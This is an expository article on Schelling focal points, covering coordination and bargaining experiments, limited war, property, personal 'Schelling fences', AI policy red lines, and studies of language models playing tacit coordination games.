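With values of 6 and 5, the nearby discs still helped a good deal, so labels can do more than break ties between equal payoffs. But conflict weakened their effect here too. The result for 10 and 1 is not strong evidence against Schelling, because his argument covers only players who need some match more than they need their favourite one. That isn't true of a player who would get 1 from the focal point and 10 from the other match. The drop from 84.4 to 64.8 per cent is harder to reconcile with his argument.

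One possible explanation is that these experiments make the conflict unusually obvious. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know exactly what each outcome is worth to somebody else. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, therefore hid some or all of the values from 118 students. When both discs were worth £10 to both players and everyone knew it, the nearby discs produced a match rate of 80 per cent. When one disc was worth £11 to both players and the other £10, the rate was 58 per cent.

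Hiding the other player's values lowered the match rate slightly, to 52 per cent. These players didn't know whether their interests conflicted, and knowing their own values couldn't help them coordinate, because their partner couldn't see which disc was worth more to them. Still, 66 per cent of those who claimed only one disc took the one worth more to them. When neither player knew which disc was worth more to whom, the match rate rose to 64 per cent. These players had only position as a clue, as did players with equal payoffs, but they used it less. The possibility of conflict alone seems to distract people from a clue they would otherwise follow.

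People might also reject a focal point because it leaves them poorer than their partner. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) tested this separately from conflict of interest, using what they call the pizza night game. A husband and wife want to meet at one of two pizza restaurants. The wife will enjoy the meal more than her husband at either one, so their payoffs are unequal, but neither has a reason to prefer one restaurant. Even when one player got 17 and the other 4, pairs matched more often than in games where each player wanted a different outcome. The main obstacle is therefore that the disadvantaged player would do better from a different match, rather than that they get less than their partner.

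### Making the focal point easier to see

Schelling's argument also requires both players to recognise the focal option. Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, reasoned that two people are more likely than one to spot it. They compared 48 individuals with 50 groups of two, whose members discussed each choice in a chat window. The players saw a pie with one red slice and two white ones, and had to choose the same slice as another individual or group. When payoffs were unequal, one white slice paid the same as the red slice and the other swapped the two sides' payoffs.

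| Payoffs from a match | Match rate, individuals | Match rate, groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £5 each | 70% | 96% |
| £5.10 and £5 | 36% | 60% |
| £6 and £5 | 44% | 54% |
| £8 and £3 | 42% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 32% | 31% |

Groups did much better than individuals when the conflict was small, which suggests that some individuals had failed to see the red slice as a solution. This advantage disappeared when the conflict was large.

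On a bargaining table with discs worth £10 and £1, groups matched 30 per cent of the time and individuals 48 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the groups nearer the £1 disc claimed it. Given that 88 per cent of the groups nearer the £10 disc claimed that one, claiming the £1 disc was worth £0.88 on average, while claiming the £10 disc was worth £1.20.

Making the clue itself more striking also helps players. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, gave 210 students pies with two, three, seven or eleven slices, one red and the rest white. The red slice stands out more when there are more white ones. When a match paid each player £10, increasing the number of slices from two to eleven raised the match rate from 58 to 85 per cent. In four games with conflicting interests, with payoffs ranging from £10.10 and £10 to £15 and £6, the same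 increase raised the rate from about 50 per cent to between 57 and 61 per cent.

Part of Schelling's difficulty, then, was that earlier experiments had used weak clues. But even the most striking pie with conflicting payoffs produced only about the same match rate as the least striking pie with equal payoffs. Without an added assumption about how players notice labels, neither level-k theory nor team reasoning predicts that extra white slices will help players match.

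Rojo Arjona and colleagues had 98 other students play with all four kinds of pie. These students chose red more often than the first group did, even on the two-slice pie, perhaps because they had learned from the larger pies that the red slice was useful for coordinating.

Labels attached to the players can also help them coordinate. The survey of bargaining experiments describes an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which pairs reached the outcome that one player, called Row, preferred only 19 per cent of the time when both chose at once. The figure rose to 62 per cent when Row chose first, even though the other player did not learn what Row had chosen. It rose to 96 per cent when Row could send a single non-binding message. As in Schelling's puzzle with the letter R, an unanswered proposal gave both players something to coordinate on.

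### When people can negotiate

Schelling noticed that negotiators often settle on outcomes that stand out, even though people who can talk freely should not need such clues. They favour round numbers, so a car salesman who quotes a lowest price of $2,507.63 invites the buyer to ask for $2,500. Offers to "split the difference" often end an argument, even when the difference is large. Precedent has a similar effect. One strike settlement can set the pattern for the next, and several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on equal shares within a few years of the Second World War.

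Schelling's explanation is that negotiators still have to coordinate. Both sides usually prefer any of a range of agreements to no agreement. Within that range, each side would concede a little more if it had to, and the other side often knows this. Neither can settle until it expects the other to stop conceding, and each side's expectation depends on the other's. An outcome that differs in kind from its neighbours gives both sides a place to stop. Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent and comes down to 50 can hold firm by arguing that there is no other obvious place to stop, but someone who comes down to 49 seems likely to keep conceding.

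If this is right, much of a negotiator's skill lies in shaping the problem before talks begin. A committee dividing "dues" may think of different precedents from one dividing "taxes". A negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can add complications until it no longer stands out, as Schelling did with his extra details about the taxpayers.

Schelling also used deadlines to connect open negotiation with silent bargaining. If talks must end at a fixed time, each side must at the last moment make a final claim without hearing the other's answer. If both know which outcome they would reach then, neither has a reason to accept less beforehand.

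### Whether equal splits are focal or fair

Equal division is the most common example of an outcome that stands out, but people may choose it simply because they think it is fair. Evidence for this comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. Offers average between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, according to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, and people often reject offers below 20 per cent. The second person has already seen the offer and doesn't have to guess, so a need to coordinate can't explain the rejections. People who reject low offers may dislike unequal outcomes, want to punish unkindness, or be following a social norm.

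Fairness does not fully explain which outcome players choose, because people can apply it in several ways. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, pairs bargained over 100 points, each of which gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning that player's own prize. If the prizes were $20 and $5, an equal division of the points would give the players expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. Giving 20 points to the player with the $20 prize and 80 to the other would give them expected winnings of $4 each. Players who knew both prizes tended towards equal winnings. But when the player with the smaller prize didn't know the other's, pairs tended to divide the points equally. A player who knew both prizes and cared about equal winnings could still have offered them, so the pairs seem to have settled on the kind of equality that both players could recognise.

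Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found a similar mixture in 1992. Two players shared £10 if they pooled four aces and their claims added up to no more than £10. When each held two aces, 95 per cent claimed £5. When one player held three, only 52 per cent of the players with three claimed £5, while 24 per cent claimed £6. Few claimed the £7.50 that matched their share of the aces. The cards changed what people claimed, though perhaps because some thought that contributing more aces entitled them to more money. The same doubt applies to Schelling's tax puzzle, since many people think taxes should rise with income.

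Schelling accepted that people care about fairness, but argued that a fair outcome gets much of its influence from drawing both sides' attention to it. The effects of fairness and shared attention are hard to separate because, as *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* points out, the equal split in most experiments also gave the players the largest combined payoff.

In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues tested how these considerations compete when players can negotiate. Two players had 90 seconds to make and withdraw claims to discs on a bargaining table, and each could see the other's claims on the screen. They rarely left a disc unclaimed, and they chose the least unequal of the divisions that used every disc, even when the discs' positions suggested a different one. Position mattered mainly when several divisions were equally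 efficient and equally equal, and it then influenced who got the larger share. The fixed deadline made this a fair test of Schelling's argument about the last moment, yet the labels that had guided silent players did little more than break ties, since players who can exchange proposals don't need an option to stand out before they can agree on it.

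## How the idea is used: limits on war, personal rules, AI governance and AI agents

Enemies at war can rarely negotiate, and each has reason to distrust the other's offers. Schelling thought they could still keep a war limited if both preferred the limits to fighting without any. But he argued that limits reached without negotiation must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

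### Limits on war

Schelling's main example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. A rule allowing "some gas" would have had to specify how much, where and in what circumstances. Schelling lists several candidates, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these might have been more sensible or more even-handed than a total ban. But "no gas" needed no explanation, while neither side could count on the other to think of the same partial limit, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit.

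In the Korean War, the limit on weapons fell between nuclear weapons and all others. Schelling doubted that the two sides could have settled on a maximum size of nuclear weapon, because no size stands out except zero. The narrow waist of the peninsula also provided a natural limit, since an army that advanced to it could stop there without seeming bound to go further. In Indochina, the United States helped the French with equipment but not with people. Schelling thought it could have added air power and still shown where its involvement ended, but that sending a few ground troops would not have shown a clear limit.

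A side that is losing may still respect a limit like this, because once it breaks the limit, nobody can be sure of finding another in time. For the same reason, Schelling saw a danger in threats to retaliate at a place of one's own choosing. A local attack marks out an area where the fighting might stay, and retaliating somewhere else removes that boundary without suggesting a new one.

None of this makes limited war likely, and Schelling did not claim that it does. He thought the best evidence that such limits are possible was not his theory but the fact that gas went unused and the Korean War stayed limited. His theory helps predict where the limits will fall, but even for that it rests on a handful of cases whose outcomes he already knew. Fear of retaliation could also explain why neither side used gas, but not why they settled on none rather than a little.

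Schelling therefore wanted governments to prepare by keeping channels open and deciding who would send and receive messages. An adversary might refuse to help because refusing could make the other side more careful to avoid war, just as a parachutist has to be more careful with the plane if his partner won't discuss where to meet after a crash.

### Property and leadership

Schelling's warring states have no higher authority to enforce a limit. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that authority within a society also depends on focal points. The argument starts from two people who could each claim a valuable asset. With the asset worth 99 and a fight costing each of them 1, the payoffs are:

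| | B claims | B defers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A claims | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| A defers | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

If both expect A to claim the asset, B does best to defer, so A in effect owns it, and the reverse holds if both expect B to claim. In a third equilibrium, each claims at random with probability 99/(99 + 1), or 99 per cent. They then fight about 98 per cent of the time, which uses up the asset's whole value, so each expects to gain nothing. Myerson treats this third equilibrium as a society without settled property.

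In the model, a handshake can transfer an asset that nobody moves, because it changes who each person expects to claim it. A mutual friend could decide who gets the asset by tossing a coin, and the loser would respect the result only to avoid a fight. But the loser would also like a second toss, so the two must agree on whose decision is final. Myerson suggests that societies have consulted oracles partly because there is nobody higher to appeal to. A political leader has the same power if everyone expects everyone else to accept the leader's rulings. People use the word "legitimacy" for whatever singles out that person, such as a tradition about a royal family.

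B should defer only if B thinks the probability *q* that A will claim is above 99 per cent, because claiming is worth 99(1 − *q*) − *q* to B. If B stood to lose 99 instead of 1 in a fight, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Recognition alone therefore protects property only weakly when the prize is large and the loss from fighting is small, and the laboratory evidence on opposed interests gives little reason to expect 99 per cent confidence. Police and courts increase the loss from contesting a claim. Myerson replies that these institutions depend on expectations too, because officials keep their privileges only while others recognise them as the rightful holders of office.

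A leader's plan will fail if people can gain by breaking it, however clearly the leader announces it. Myerson compares two islands where people meet in pairs and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each. When the two types meet, the friendly person gets nothing and the aggressive one gets 40. Islanders who expect aggression are stuck with 20, since anyone who tries friendliness alone drops to zero. A trusted leader could move them all to 50, but only because universal friendliness is also a Nash equilibrium, where anyone who turned aggressive alone would drop to 40.

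### Rules for a future self

Scott Alexander (2012), writing on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, applied the idea to one person over time. He imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might take five pills, since he would still be 95 per cent of his old pacifist self. But the Gandhi who decides about a sixth pill is already less reluctant to murder. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5 per cent more murderous, the 95 per cent Gandhi will plan to stop at 90, the 90 per cent Gandhi at 85, and so on until he is killing people in the streets.

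Alexander calls the solution a *Schelling fence*, a dividing line that a person commits in advance to defend. For example, Gandhi could leave the things he treasures most with a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill.

A more ordinary case is somebody who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth a little lost sleep, and at 12:10 another ten do too. But if midnight is the only stopping time that stands out, the player's real choice at midnight is between stopping and probably playing until morning.

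This use stays close to Schelling's. The successive selves want different things, and the later ones cannot negotiate with the earlier ones. A player who goes past midnight has no obvious place left to stop, like Schelling's negotiator who slips from 50 per cent to 49. However, the original Gandhi moves first and can impose a penalty on his successors, which Schelling's silent players could not do to each other. The less a limit stands out, the more it depends on a penalty. Gandhi needs one because five pills does not stand out from four or six, as no pills would. Midnight is more conspicuous, so it depends less on a penalty.

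Fences also have a drawback. A person's views may change for good reasons, and the fence then holds them to a judgement they made when they knew less.

Alexander extends the argument to groups. Suppose that 49 per cent of a country would ban every religion and that each of fifty-one small religions has 1 per cent of the population. If the religions stand by while the government bans a few of them, the rest can no longer outvote the 49 per cent. The religions can coordinate more easily on defending every religion than on a list of exceptions, and Alexander defends broad rights to free speech in the same way. Yet parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without adopting wider bans. Alexander's explanation is that tradition can also make an exception stand out. That is plausible, but it means we can't use the argument to predict which exceptions will lead to more.

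### Categories, defaults and hubs

Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, used the term *Schelling categories* in 2019 for classifications that people choose because others can apply them in the same way. Davis imagines two types of thing, A and B, that differ slightly in forty features. Anyone who could see all forty would rarely mistake the type, but two people have to classify an item identically when each can look at only one feature. A guess based on any one of the forty is right about 69 per cent of the time, so two people who look at different features agree only about 57 per cent of the time. A guess based on a forty-first feature is right 75 per cent of the time. If both people look at that one, they always agree, though they are both wrong in a quarter of cases.

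This is Schelling's problem in a new setting, and the forty-first feature stands out because it is the most informative. Davis's everyday example is the age of adulthood. People disagree about who is mature enough to vote or sign contracts, but everyone can work out a person's age. This example stretches the term "Schelling point" a little, since legislators discuss the age and write it down. Davis also warns that people may learn to pass a simple test without having the quality it stands for, as when a bank makes nearly everyone a vice president.

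In Raymond Arnold's *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"* (2019), the term means something closer to a safe default. Arnold borrows an example from Duncan Sabien in which five hunters share whatever they catch. Each hunter spends 5 points to hunt stag, and the hunt brings in 50, but only if all five take part. A hunter who goes after rabbit spends 1 point and brings in 3. Everyone gains 5 points if they all hunt stag and 2 if they all hunt rabbit. If one hunts rabbit while the others hunt stag, the four stag hunters lose 4.4 points each and the rabbit hunter loses only 0.4.

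On these figures, a hunter should choose stag only when more than 46 per cent sure that all four others will. If the four decide independently, each must be at least 82 per cent likely to choose stag. This explains why sensible people often ignore appeals to join a project that would benefit them all. Arnold advises assuming "rabbit" unless someone has made sure that everybody knows that everybody is committed, for example by collecting pledges first.

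The advice is sound, but rabbit is attractive because of its payoffs, which would make it the cautious choice even if it didn't stand out. Stag stands out as the best choice for all five hunters. Their expectations may still converge on rabbit, so Arnold keeps the part of Schelling's idea about converging expectations.

Rickard, in *Schelling Point*, uses the term more loosely, applying it to how companies price products, where people live and which platforms they post on. A newcomer to a popular platform doesn't have to guess where others will be, because they can see where everyone already is. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* keeps the original guessing game. In its version, players try to give the same verdict on a moral question by working out what a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on.

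### Red lines for AI

Writers on AI policy have used the term both loosely and strictly. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* (2024) applies it to proposals that are easy to understand and pass on. Its clearest example is "Shut it all down", the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted governments to halt research on systems smarter than humans. This use is loose because campaigners can talk to each other. A short slogan may help their campaign without leading governments to expect each other to follow the proposal.

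The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI. More than 200 prominent people had signed it by its launch in September 2025, according to the OECD. In an online exchange about the call, a critic objected that a red line needs an identifiable threshold. One of the campaign's examples was a ban on AI systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without permission. But models get better at the relevant tests little by little, and the critic saw no "particular schelling threshold" along the way, which is the same objection Schelling made to "some gas" as a limit on war.

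Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who helped run the campaign, answered that if no threshold stands out, governments should create one. He argued that aviation and nuclear safety use limits such as one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe per year. That limit could have been ten times higher or lower, but what matters is that it exists. Technical experts could work out the details and update them as the science changes.

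Segerie is right that an arbitrary number can work. But an aviation regulator can inspect and ground aircraft, so its number doesn't need to stand out. Rival governments have no common regulator, and a threshold that experts revise from time to time is hard to defend as a fixed limit. As with Gandhi's five pills, an inconspicuous limit needs a penalty to enforce it. Some of the campaign's examples don't have this weakness. A ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons, for instance, differs in kind from the alternatives, much as "no gas" did.

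A conspicuous line may also be in the wrong place. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewed researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A score on a named test is easy to check, but a dangerous system might fall short of it and a harmless one might reach it. Another participant worried that early lines would hold back useful work. Davis describes this drawback in any category simple enough for everyone to apply. A former researcher at a leading AI company accepted the drawback, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

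Whether governments would respect a line depends on what they want. If each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, they are in a stag hunt, and a clear line with good verification could make them confident enough to stay behind it. If each would gain by crossing the line while the others held back, restraint is not an equilibrium, and Myerson's argument implies that no line will hold without penalties that change the payoffs.

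### Language models in Schelling's games

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The tasks were again picking, guessing and matching. They put each question to a model 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders, and compared the model's answers with the human participants' answers. Their main results come from seven models that anyone can download, made by Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI.

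When trying to match, these seven models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. In one Nottingham question, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list of times of the week, while the models split between two answers. Another question listed four American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first, which didn't help them match because the order was random.

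More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a more elaborate justification and then chose the first option anyway. When asked to choose among five years, models often chose 1979 because it was the only prime, which few people would notice.

The models coordinated much better, at or above the human level, when they were told that they and their partner came from Nottingham and were asked what a person from there would like. Nearly all of them chose Saturday night. But this prompt gave the models a shared clue, so their improvement doesn't show that they could have found one for themselves. The prompt also failed on the Florida question. When the researchers instead told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they picked Ontario and reached an NCI of 2.86. People coordinated about as well, with an NCI of 2.88, but on a different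 answer.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a bargaining game in which two players each decide which of them should get each disc, and both lose money on any disc they disagree about. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, mostly avoided disagreements. Combined winnings averaged 60.8, compared with 51.5 when both players were human.

In a third experiment, models used maps to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found. Prompts about conspicuous places made almost no difference overall. The best prompt cut the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres in 36 cases where the hiker was found near a landmark such as a trail junction or lake. However, the researchers identified those cases using the hiker's true location, which a rescue team would not know. It is also unclear whether lost hikers try to go where they expect searchers to look.

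### Reasoning about each other or sharing habits

Two copies of a model that always gives the same answer will match without any reasoning about each other. A better test of coordination is how much their answers converge when they are told to match. The table gives the average NCI for people and for two families of models.

| | Amsterdam, just picking | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, just picking | Nottingham, trying to match |
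| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Meta's Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Models from one family match more easily than a mixture does, which is why Llama models on their own beat people on the Nottingham questions. But most of that agreement was already there when the models were just picking, without trying to match. People's picks were hardly more concentrated than chance when they were just picking, and trying to match raised their NCI by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, compared with 0.15 to 0.29 for the models. On a question about prizes, where people mostly matched by choosing money, trying to match slightly lowered the models' NCI.

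This points to shared habits, though it doesn't rule out reasoning. Lewis's account of salience implies that a player who expects others to have the same favourite should choose it.

*Can LLMs Coordinate?* tested five models from different companies, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 75 short prompts and told them to match each other. The models did well on prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where they answered "Paris", and less well on open-ended ones. GPT-5 did best, agreeing with an average of 1.84 of the other four. In its written reasoning on one prompt, Claude described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "Schelling point answer". But the experiment had no comparison group of models answering without trying to match, so it can't show how much recognising the problem helped.

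Games that reward players for choosing differently separate the two explanations better, because shared habits hurt players in those games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play one another and told them they were copies. The models beat the equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell below it when the players had to choose differently or stood to gain most from different outcomes. Most models also fell below it in team games with three options. Larger models did not reliably do better.

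Habits that help copies of a model match each other can make it harder for the model to match a person. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the NCI when trying to match was 0.54 lower than among people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones. The prompt about local culture reduced those gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.
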